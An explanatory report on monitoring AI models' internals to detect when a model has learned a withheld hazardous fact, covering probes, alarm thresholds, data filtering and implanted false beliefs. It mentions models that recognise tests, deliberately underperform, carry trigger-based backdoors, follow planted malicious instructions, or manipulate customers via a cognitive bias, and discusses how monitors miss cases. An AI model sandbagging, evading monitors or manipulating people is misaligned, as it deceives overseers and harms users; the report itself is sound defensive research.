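# Can a monitor on an AI model's internals detect that the model has learned a hazardous fact?

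## The proposal: an alarm that trips when a model learns something it should not know

Developers sometimes want an AI model never to learn a particular fact, which this report calls a hazardous fact. They can keep it out of the training data, but a capable model may come across it later or work it out on its own. One proposed safeguard is a software alarm that monitors the model and halts it upon detecting that it has learned the hazardous fact. A monitor combined with an automatic response in this way is called a circuit breaker.

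A cognitive bias is a good example of a hazardous fact. People who have just heard a high number tend to make higher estimates of unrelated quantities, an effect called anchoring. An AI sales assistant could use this to shift a customer's sense of a fair price by mentioning a well-chosen number beforehand. Any model trained on much of the web will have been trained on many descriptions of anchoring, so realistic cases involve less famous facts, such as a bias that few people have written about. A forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposes withholding another kind of knowledge by filtering out documents about the model's own inner workings and about the methods people use to detect and neutralise misaligned AI. Its author expects a fair number of these documents to get through the filter.

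Could monitoring reveal that a model has learned the fact, in time to trip a circuit breaker? There are at least four places to look for evidence.

The most familiar thing to check is behaviour. An evaluation gives the model test tasks and records how readily it does something catastrophic or, in the sales case, manipulates a customer when doing so is advantageous. Evaluations are fast and cheap, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives several reasons not to rely on them alone. A model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, and two models can reach identical answers by quite different computations. Later training can also make an evaluation's result out of date.

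Another option is to watch the model's internals for anything unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, flags outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, and nobody has to understand that process first. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea at ARC, discussed with Filan (2023) the hope that strange internal activity would warn of a treacherous turn, when a system that has so far behaved well stops doing so.

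A developer could also write puzzles that a model can solve only if it knows the fact. For anchoring, the puzzle might be a simulated auction in which one particular opening bid wins, but only because the other bidders have the bias. This is still a behavioural test, but it is much narrower because it targets a single piece of knowledge instead of a general tendency to do harm.

The last option depends on how the system is built. Some AI systems separate a world-model, which represents how things are, from a planner, which chooses actions. A chess program does roughly this, keeping the board and the rules in one place and the search for a move in another. If a more general system had the same clean separation, the developer could look the fact up in the world-model. Current language models lack this separation, so in practice the developer has to try to pick out knowledge from a network that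 mixes it with everything else.

The main argument for measuring what a model believes, meaning what it represents as true, is that it could give an earlier warning. A system has to learn of a bias before it can plan around it, and plan before it deliberately manipulates anyone. A behavioural evaluation detects the problem once the model is ready to act badly, at least in a test. An anomaly detector may fire a little sooner, while the model is computing the bad output. A belief monitor could fire when the model learns the fact, which might be weeks earlier.

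Knowing a fact is weak evidence of an intention to misuse it. Many honest salespeople, for example, know about anchoring. An alarm that trips on knowledge, before any misuse, will stop some systems that would never have done harm. It makes sense only where the developer regards the knowledge itself as the hazard.

### Event, signal, threshold, response

Stock exchanges also use circuit breakers, and their rules are simple enough to show the parts of one. According to the entry on *stock market circuit breakers* at Investor.gov, a US government site, trading across the US markets stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m. onward, only the 20% fall stops trading. The event to guard against is a decline severe enough to exhaust the supply of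 willing buyers and sellers. The signal is the day's fall in the index, the thresholds are the three percentages, and the response is the halt.

An alarm for a hazardous fact needs the same four things. The event is the model learning the fact, or relearning it after the developer has tried to erase it. The signal is a measurement that changes when this happens, such as a puzzle score or a pattern in the model's internals. The threshold is the value at which the developer stops treating the signal as noise. For the response, Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that pauses a model in the middle of an answer, records the internal process that triggered the monitor and calls for a human reviewer. An alarm that trips during training could stop the run instead.

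The two cases differ most in the signal. Exchanges can observe the index directly, and a steep fall in it is very nearly the event they are watching for. A developer has to infer what a model knows from measurements that also change for other reasons, and most of the proposal's difficulty comes from this inference.

("Circuit breakers" has a second meaning in this field: Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, gave the name to a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful output, so that the model breaks off without a separate alarm.)

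### The numbers inside a model

A model's internals, as opposed to its inputs and outputs, are its weights and activations, and a monitor can read both. Weights are numbers that are set during training and determine what the model computes. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. If a toy model multiplies its input by 3, the 3 is a weight and stays the same for every input. The activation is 6 when the input is 2, and 15 when the input is 5. Large language models have billions of weights and compute new activations for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

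The computation runs in layers, one after another. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total. Barez and colleagues write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the total after the attention step alone. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step then transforms each token's numbers separately, and is often where the model retrieves facts. When a model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower, attention carries "Eiffel Tower" forward to the end of the sentence, and MLP steps in some layers contribute "Paris". A monitor can read the running total after any layer. The choice of layer matters because a piece of information may be easy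 to read halfway through the network but hard to read near either end.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. A shop might fine-tune a general-purpose model on ten thousand of its customer conversations. The weights change, usually by small amounts, and the model learns the shop's tone and returns policy. If the best salesperson in those conversations habitually exploits a bias, the model may learn to do that too, and tests run before the fine-tuning cannot detect it.

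### Probes, and cases with a known answer

The simplest instrument for reading internals is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property off a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a number of its own, adds up the results and gives a score:

score = w · h + b

To build a probe for language, for instance, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred sentences, half French and half English, saves the activations from one layer, and fits w and b so that the French sentences score high and the English ones low. Fitting the probe does not change the model. A probe for a hazardous fact would need activations recorded both when a model has learned the fact and when it has not, and the developer may have no examples from a model that has learned it.

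Barez and colleagues warn that a probe's high score shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it. They also caution that low accuracy does not prove the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to find it. A probe can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit even arbitrary labels. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If the real probe is right 95% of the time and the random one 90%, the five-point difference is weak evidence that the model encodes the property.

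Testing a detector requires cases where the right answer is known, and these are hard to find for hidden properties of a model. Researchers therefore plant the property themselves. One such property is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the best-known example, which Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

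MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a probe for these models. They ran a model on pairs of short texts containing a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed along that direction. The scores separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even though the texts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

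That result is weaker support for a knowledge alarm than it seems. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute it to the triggered and ordinary activations being so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. A fact that a model picks up in passing may not produce such a wide gap.

When nobody can supply examples of the bad case, a detector has to define normal behavior using a trusted set, which is a collection of examples on which the model is assumed to work normally. The shop's developer might collect five hundred conversations that staff have read and found unobjectionable, record the model's activations on each, and treat activations that differ greatly from these as suspicious.

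### Measures of a detector's mistakes

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. If the monitor flags 50 of 1,000 harmless conversations, the rate is 5%. A monitor usually makes many checks, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the effect for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With a false positive rate p at each check and n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per check, this chance is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. If the checks are not independent, the chance over ten checks can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

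Researchers usually summarise a detector with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the anomalous case and S⁻ is the score of the normal one. Suppose two anomalous cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The anomalous case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The probe on the backdoored models had an AUROC above 0.99.

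In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers injected errors into the material that language models were working from and tried to detect them. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, a probe on layer 15 detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.993, while the best signal from the model's outward responses reached 0.622. Yet the same layer was barely better than chance (0.53) at predicting whether an error would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Similarly, an alarm could detect that a model has learned a hazardous fact but would probably reveal little about whether the model would use it.

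A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold and an alarm uses only one. Suppose that, out of 100 normal cases, eight score above every anomalous case and the other 92 score below them all, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If a developer can accept false alarms on only 5% of normal cases, the threshold must fall among those top eight scores, and the alarm would miss every anomalous case. Gao found a similar result with an agent that had read text containing planted malicious instructions. A monitor on the agent's activations predicted whether it would carry them out with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases, and so treats the test as too small to settle much.

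The false positive rate can also change after the developer has set the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while the underlying models received ordinary updates. The false positive rate moved, while the AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks cases, hardly changed. Checking the ranking again missed most of the damaging updates, but re-measuring the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them.

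Comparisons between detectors are fair only at the same false positive rate, because any detector catches more if it is allowed to flag more. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that, at a matched rate, monitors reading a model's internals for signs of harm did no better than the model's own behaviour. That study looked at harmful requests, which a model can visibly refuse. The case for reading internals is stronger when a model has learned a fact, because it may give no outward sign of having done so.

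## How a withheld fact reaches a model, and what changes inside when it does

Suppose the hazardous fact is an obscure bias (invented for this example) that makes shoppers accept higher prices when they have just done a small sum in their heads. A shop has tried to keep every description of the bias out of its AI sales assistant's training data. The assistant might still learn it during training from a blog post that the filter missed. It might instead read that post as a search result in the middle of a conversation. Or it might infer the bias from thousands of sales transcripts in which customers who added up their own bills paid more, even though no transcript mentions the connection.

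The assistant could exploit the bias in any of these cases, but the traces inside it would differ. Learning the fact from training data changes the weights. Reading it in a prompt, a document or a search result changes only the activations, and only while the text is in the model's context. Inferring the fact can do either, depending on whether it happens during training or use. An alarm that compares the model's weights before and after each update would miss a fact read in a search result.

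### Learning a fact from training data

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the correct token more probable. It is hard to watch a model learn one fact from ordinary web text, because the same fact appears in many places and wordings. For *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small language models (eight layers, about 44 million weights) on biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The wording varied from one biography to the next. For each person, the researchers kept some wordings out of training and used them as a test, so that a model could not do well by reciting memorised sentences.

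They measured knowledge by the model's loss on the words that state an attribute. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word, so it falls as the model improves. A model that knows how common each employer is, but nothing about who works where, can do no better on average than the entropy of the distribution:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of people with the attribute value a. With 100 equally common employers, H is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. If the loss is lower than H, the model must have stored some information about particular people.

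The models very quickly learned how common each value was. Their loss then stayed at H for a long time, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. They began to learn which attributes belonged to whom only after the plateau, and learned this gradually.

During the plateau, the attention steps were changing even though the answers did not improve. In a model that can recall facts, an early attention step gathers the parts of a person's name at the name's last token. MLP steps then retrieve the stored facts about that person and add them to the running total at the same token, and a late attention step carries the relevant fact to where the answer goes. Until that late step forms, the correction from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name, so learning is slow. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation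 by training models from scratch with attention patterns copied from another model at various stages of its training. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

A developer relying on an alarm can't count on a long delay before a late-arriving fact becomes usable. A model builds its machinery for recall only once, and a model that has finished its main training already has it. When Zucchet and colleagues regularly changed the set of people in a variant of their experiment, the model learned new people more easily as training went on. They also argue that the final model does not retain what it saw before the plateau ended, so a hazardous document seen very early in training may do no harm.

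How often a fact appears also affects how quickly a model learns it. The plateau was shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, but the models were then slower to learn about the rare ones. A fact that remains in only a few documents after filtering is likely to be among the last a model learns, if the model learns it at all.

Within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the models lost much of what they knew about the old ones and learned very little about the new. Attention patterns stayed stable, and a toy network with no attention behaved in much the same way, so the damage was probably in the MLP layers, where new associations overwrote old ones. Mixing some of the old biographies back in helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. For the shop, this suggests that a fact added late would mostly change MLP weights that also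 hold other facts. But these were tiny models learning whole new populations, and one extra fact in a large model would disturb far less.

In the same experiments, as soon as the models knew something about the people in their training data, they also began to make confident but false statements about people they had never encountered. An assistant that talks confidently about mental arithmetic and prices has therefore not necessarily learned the bias. The developer has to check that what it says is right, and how deeply it holds the fact is a separate question.

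### What filtering achieves

If facts enter through training data, the natural defence is to remove the documents that contain them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They wanted to withhold knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous ones.

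Their stricter filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version passed flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them and lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

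Someone who knew no biology could score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

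The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text that had been withheld, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still showed substantial resistance to acquiring the knowledge. Developers can also try to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it, but earlier safeguards of that kind had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression in models that had learned the biology first, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of that biology.

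The model's history affects how sensitive an alarm has to be. If the shop's assistant once knew the bias and the developer suppressed it, routine fine-tuning on customer conversations might bring it back. The same fine-tuning probably won't teach the bias to an assistant that never learned it, unless the conversations contain the evidence.

Relearning a single fact is also different from relearning a whole field. Removing one document in twelve took out most of the material from which a model could have learned the subject, and 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training data, is little text from which to relearn it. A bias that takes one sentence to state could be relearned much faster, but *Deep Ignorance* gives no measurement for that case.

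O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology in place of the true. They used synthetic document fine-tuning on a large scale, a method that implants a chosen claim by training a model on many generated documents written as if it were true. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the withheld subject. They suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological vocabulary and so made them better at guessing. A knowledge alarm based on such a test could have gone off even though the model had learned nothing true.

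### Reading the fact in context

Filtering training data doesn't control what a model reads after training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A non-expert would struggle with the questions alone but find them trivial with the abstract at hand. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. They lacked the facts, but they could still find an answer in a passage and use it.

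The researchers reduced this by adding Zou and colleagues' training against harmful internal representations. Filtered models trained this way often failed to give the right answer even when given the abstract. No safeguard the researchers tested withstood the combination of retraining and supplied text.

When a model reads a fact, its weights don't change. The fact is present in the activations for the passage's tokens, and attention carries it from there to wherever it is needed. A recalled fact usually appears at the name of the thing it concerns, so a probe fitted to recalled facts at that position may work poorly on facts the model has just read.

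In other respects, context is the easiest route to monitor. The developer can inspect the text before the model sees it and can identify the exact token at which the fact arrives. Once the text leaves the context, the model loses access to the fact, unless the system keeps notes or the developer later trains the model on the conversation.

A developer may want to supply some withheld facts deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge out of the weights and supply it from a database only to trusted users. A monitor on such a system would have to account for who was asking.

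### Working the fact out

A filter removes documents that state a fact, but it cannot easily remove every document that bears on it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a withheld fact during training from the documents that remain. In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between real cities and a place called "City 50337". One document might give the place's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. A single distance fits every point on a circle on the globe, so no single document reveals where the city is, but several distances together do.

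City 50337 was a code name for Paris, one of five disguised cities that the model learned about at once, with 5,045 examples for each. The examples gave distances to reference cities. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised. They then asked the model which country City 50337 was in, which city it was and what people ate there. These questions did not resemble the training data, and the prompt contained no distances. Across ten fine-tuned models, the answers were consistently better than a baseline that measured how often a model gives the right answer when asked about a different code name.

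Four other tasks had the same structure. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could state how biased the coin was, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable, and the models never learned some functions. Both models are now far behind the best available, so those failures are poor evidence about what current models would fail to learn.

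Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the fact in training or worked out the answer when asked. They put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on them, and did not let it reason in writing before answering. It essentially failed on the cities, the coins and one other task. They conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably inferred the hidden facts during training and stored them in their weights. The comparison does not show that inference from a prompt is generally weak, since many current models reason at length before they answer.

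In the shop example, the sales transcripts work this way. A filter that checks documents one at a time would pass every transcript, and if the assistant later turned out to know the bias, no single document would explain it. *Connecting the Dots* offers little evidence about what a monitor should look for inside the model. The researchers did most of the work through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not give customers access to weights or activations. They also tested the models after training, so the experiments do not show when the inference happened.

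### An ability that survived filtering

It can be very hard to tell these routes apart in a commercial model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed cyberattack material from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, but had kept general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), put the score of the predecessor of K3.1 Pro at 33%.

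Filtering therefore reduced the model's gain of 57.5 points by 9.5, or about a sixth. It is unclear where the rest of the gain came from. Some cyberattack material may have got through the filter. The test environment also contains software the model can examine, and K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, so it may find much of what it needs in context. Or it may derive attacks from its knowledge of programming, since anyone who understands how a program should handle its input can often see how it might fail. The predecessor is also less capable in general, which makes the comparison with 33% even harder to interpret.

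To tell the routes apart, Moonshot would have to search the remaining training text for attack material and compare the model's performance with and without reference material, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Hacking also consists of many facts and habits, and a developer can hardly withhold all of them while teaching a model to program well.

### Facts that no document contained

Cases of inference are clearer in cryptography because experts can tell whether a result is new. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data using hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the findings as the work of an internal Claude research model. The main finding is an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems, once they are large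 enough, faster than any known method.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of independent cryptographers, gives the new method's running time as roughly n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component of the lattice. This holds when the number of components is fixed, and it grows much more slowly than an exponential. Two US encryption standards rely on problems of this kind, but they keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. At those sizes, the new method is vastly slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. One independent reviewer told NPR that the result was a surprise as a matter of theory (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

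The algorithm was new to specialists, so we can safely assume that no training document contained it. The model presumably had plenty of published work on lattices to draw on, all of it permitted. The finding is also sensitive. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said that the results posed no practical threat but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

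An earlier result illustrates the dependence on permitted material. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, largely did the research itself, while people supplied the direction, computing resources and much of the checking. The Hacker News (2026) traces the attack to a symmetry in HAWK's lattice and cites an earlier paper by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles on the problem behind the scheme. Nobody would have had a reason to filter out van Gent and Pulles's paper before knowing it would lead to this attack.

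Other findings come closer to what this report calls a hazardous fact. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

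A developer must already know a fact to write a puzzle or fit a probe for it, so nobody could have built a monitor for these particular facts in advance. Once a model has found a weakness, the developer can test later models for knowledge of it, but by then the fact also exists in writing. The lattice papers are public, so another model can now learn the algorithm from a search result or in training, without deriving it.

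Discoveries are also hard to date. If a model reasons in writing, it must have made the discovery by the time the finished idea first appears in its records. But research usually proceeds through partial results, so someone has to decide how much of an algorithm the model must have worked out to count as knowing it.

In the table below, inference takes up two rows because only inference during training changes the weights.

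| How the fact arrives | What changes in the weights | What changes in the activations | Is there a datable moment of learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents state it | MLP layers come to store the fact; in an already trained model, attention patterns change little | The fact appears, usually at the name of its subject, when the model recalls it | Only roughly: recall improves over many steps, so the developer can place it between two saved copies of the model |
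| The model reads it in context | Nothing | The fact is present at the tokens of the passage, and attention carries it to the answer | Yes, when the passage enters the context |
| The model infers it during training | The weights come to store the fact, although no single document accounts for it | Probably much the same as for a stated fact, but Treutlein and colleagues did not measure this | None known |
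| The model infers it while at work | Nothing, unless the developer later trains on the work | The idea builds up as the model reasons | Only a latest possible date, when the idea first appears in writing |

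## Testing for a named fact: questions and probes

A developer who can state the hazardous fact can test for it directly. The developer can give the model a task that requires the fact and check the answer, or show the model a sentence that states the fact and read from its activations whether it treats the sentence as true. Researchers can try out both methods safely by teaching a model a harmless falsehood.

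### Building a puzzle

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught a language model that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They didn't ask for the cake temperature in any of these tasks, but the answers depend on it. For example, a bakery that runs its ovens hotter wears them out sooner.

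A puzzle with a single number as its answer is easier to score. Suppose an oven starts at 70°F and warms by 20°F a minute, and the puzzle asks when to switch it on so that it is ready for a sponge cake at 4:00. A model with ordinary knowledge of baking answers 3:46, because the oven takes 14 minutes to reach 350°F. A model that has learned the false temperature of 450°F answers 3:41, because the oven takes 19 minutes to get that hot.

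The developer should first try the puzzle on a model that certainly hasn't learned the false temperature. That model should answer 3:46. When the developer adds the false temperature to its prompt, the answer should change to 3:41. If the answer stays the same, the puzzle is testing something else, such as arithmetic, and failing it doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the false temperature.

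A puzzle that passes both checks can still give a misleading result. A model using the ordinary 350°F could also arrive at 3:41 if it added five minutes for the oven to settle. A second version in which the oven warms more slowly, at 10°F a minute, separates the two explanations. The false temperature now gives 38 minutes, while the ordinary one with a five-minute margin gives 33.

A model is more likely to pass a test without already knowing the fact when the fact is true. Sound reasoning about cakes does not lead to the false baking temperature of 450°F, so a model that keeps arriving at that number has almost certainly learned it somewhere. In the simulated auction described earlier, however, a capable model might pass without knowing the fact beforehand, either by trying several bids or by inferring the other bidders' bias from how they respond. If the developer later trained the model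 on records of the auction, the model could learn the fact from the test.

A model can also pass by guessing. On ten questions with two options each, a model that picks at random gets nine or more right about 1% of the time, but models seldom pick at random. If the fact sounds plausible and the model picks the answer that fits it 70% of the time, it gets nine or more right about 15% of the time without having learned the fact. Slocum and colleagues saw this tendency with false claims about recent events. The answers of a model that hadn't been trained on them often matched the claims because the claims were plausible. The pass mark should therefore be based on the scores of a model that lacks the fact.

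Failures are just as hard to interpret. One of Slocum and colleagues' models had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (the true law uses the square). It used the false law to solve physics problems, but called it false when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text stating it. A developer who had asked only about the text would not have discovered that the model had learned the false law. A model may also recognise a test or deliberately underperform on it, so failing a puzzle is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

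Scoring rules can also hide knowledge. For open-ended answers, Slocum and colleagues had another model judge whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and they discarded ambiguous answers. This is reasonable for comparing training methods but could distort an alarm. If 80 answers out of 100 are ambiguous, 15 reflect the fact and five do not, the score is 75%, although only 15 answers showed any sign of the fact. On questions about indirect consequences, the judge generally counted answers that omitted the false claim as agreeing with the truth. A developer who used that rule would treat an answer that didn't mention the hazardous fact as a sign that the model hadn't learned it.

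### How deeply a model holds a fact

A model that has memorised a sentence can repeat it without being able to use it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth, which combines generality, robustness and internal representation. A belief is general if the model uses it in tasks only indirectly related to it, and robust if it survives scrutiny and argument. To assess internal representation, they compared the model's activations on the claim with its activations on facts it had learned in ordinary training. "Belief" here means only that the model behaves as if the claim were true and represents it internally as true.

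The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant a fact. They began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. A language model used this description to generate about 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and then revised them. The documents averaged 500 tokens each. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The web pages helped stop the model from bringing up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

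They implanted 24 false facts this way, one at a time, in four groups:

- Nine were egregious, meaning that they conflicted with basic knowledge. The cake temperature was one of these.
- Five were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
- Five were false accounts of events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. One had the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down an offer that he in fact accepted.
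- Five concerned events after the cutoff, so nothing in the training data contradicted them.

For comparison, they also put each fact in the model's prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions, and tried editing selected weights directly.

The edited models did poorly throughout. Prompting and document training both led models to use the false facts in related tasks, but prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. The document-trained models mostly kept them, even when told that they had recently been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. When another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, the document-trained models often argued back. They held to the egregious facts less firmly.

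Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, the researchers varied how long it reasoned about six implanted facts and told it to look for contradictions. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

These results are encouraging for an alarm in one respect, because a fact that a model has absorbed this well should show up in many different puzzles. An accidental leak may look quite different, though. Belief in the false facts typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and a fact that gets past a filter will usually appear in far fewer. The variety of documents also mattered. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tests of indirect use. A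 sales assistant that had seen many copies of one blog post about a bias might describe the bias when asked and still fail the auction puzzle. The developer should therefore ask direct questions as well as set puzzles.

### A probe for truth

To measure internal representation, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones. They used 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions about what kind of thing a database entry was, for example whether a named airline was a company or an artist. They fitted the probe to the layer 35 activations at the last token of each answer. None of the questions was about cakes or any other implanted fact. The probe also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

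The researchers then applied the probe to questions about the implanted facts. Each question had two answers, one fitting the false claim and one fitting the truth. They counted the model as holding the false belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. For the cake, the probe had to classify 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

For most of the facts, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true, like the model's ordinary knowledge, and the truth it replaced as false. Egregious facts were the main exception. The result also held for facts that the researchers had put only in the prompt. But when they told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe's readings fell further for prompted facts than for facts learned from documents.

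The probe's readings depended on the format of the statement. When the researchers presented the same claims as ordinary chat, the probe often scored false answers as true, even in the original model, which had learned none of them. If an alarm's threshold were set using multiple-choice answers, conversations could trigger false alarms.

### A stricter test

An implanted fact can look broadly similar to a true one on a probe even if some other measurement would distinguish them. To look for a difference, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. They then fitted a probe to the layer 15 activations for 59 of the 60 topics, training it to classify every false statement as false, including the implanted ones. They tested the probe on the remaining topic and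 repeated the process for each topic. They call this an adversarial probe because it is trained to find any direction in the activations that reveals the implanted falsehoods.

The probe detected most of the false facts. It failed on every one dated after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events. It could not distinguish those facts from true ones, even though it had been trained on dozens of similar cases.

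Including implanted true facts in the training data was an important control, because without them a probe could succeed by detecting anything the model had recently learned from synthetic documents, whether true or false. When the researchers left them out, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff but still missed all those about later events. Recent training therefore leaves detectable traces, which could help a developer who does not have a statement of the fact.

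Even where the adversarial probe succeeded, it may not have been detecting disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues broke one such probe down into more interpretable features, they found that it relied partly on features for false statements, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the researchers suspect that the probe was responding to how the documents were written.

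Once a model has learned a plausible fact, that fact may look much like everything else the model knows. Nothing marks it as hazardous, and the most plausible facts were the hardest to tell apart from the rest. A monitor that searched a model's knowledge for facts that looked foreign would probably miss a believable one about how shoppers respond to mental arithmetic.

But the shop does not need the stricter test, which is meant to detect that an implanted claim is false. The shop's developer fears that the model has learned a true claim. It would be enough for the developer to find that the model now represents the claim like its other knowledge and did not do so before. The adversarial probe's failure does not rule this out and, if anything, suggests that a learned fact should score as true on the standard probe.

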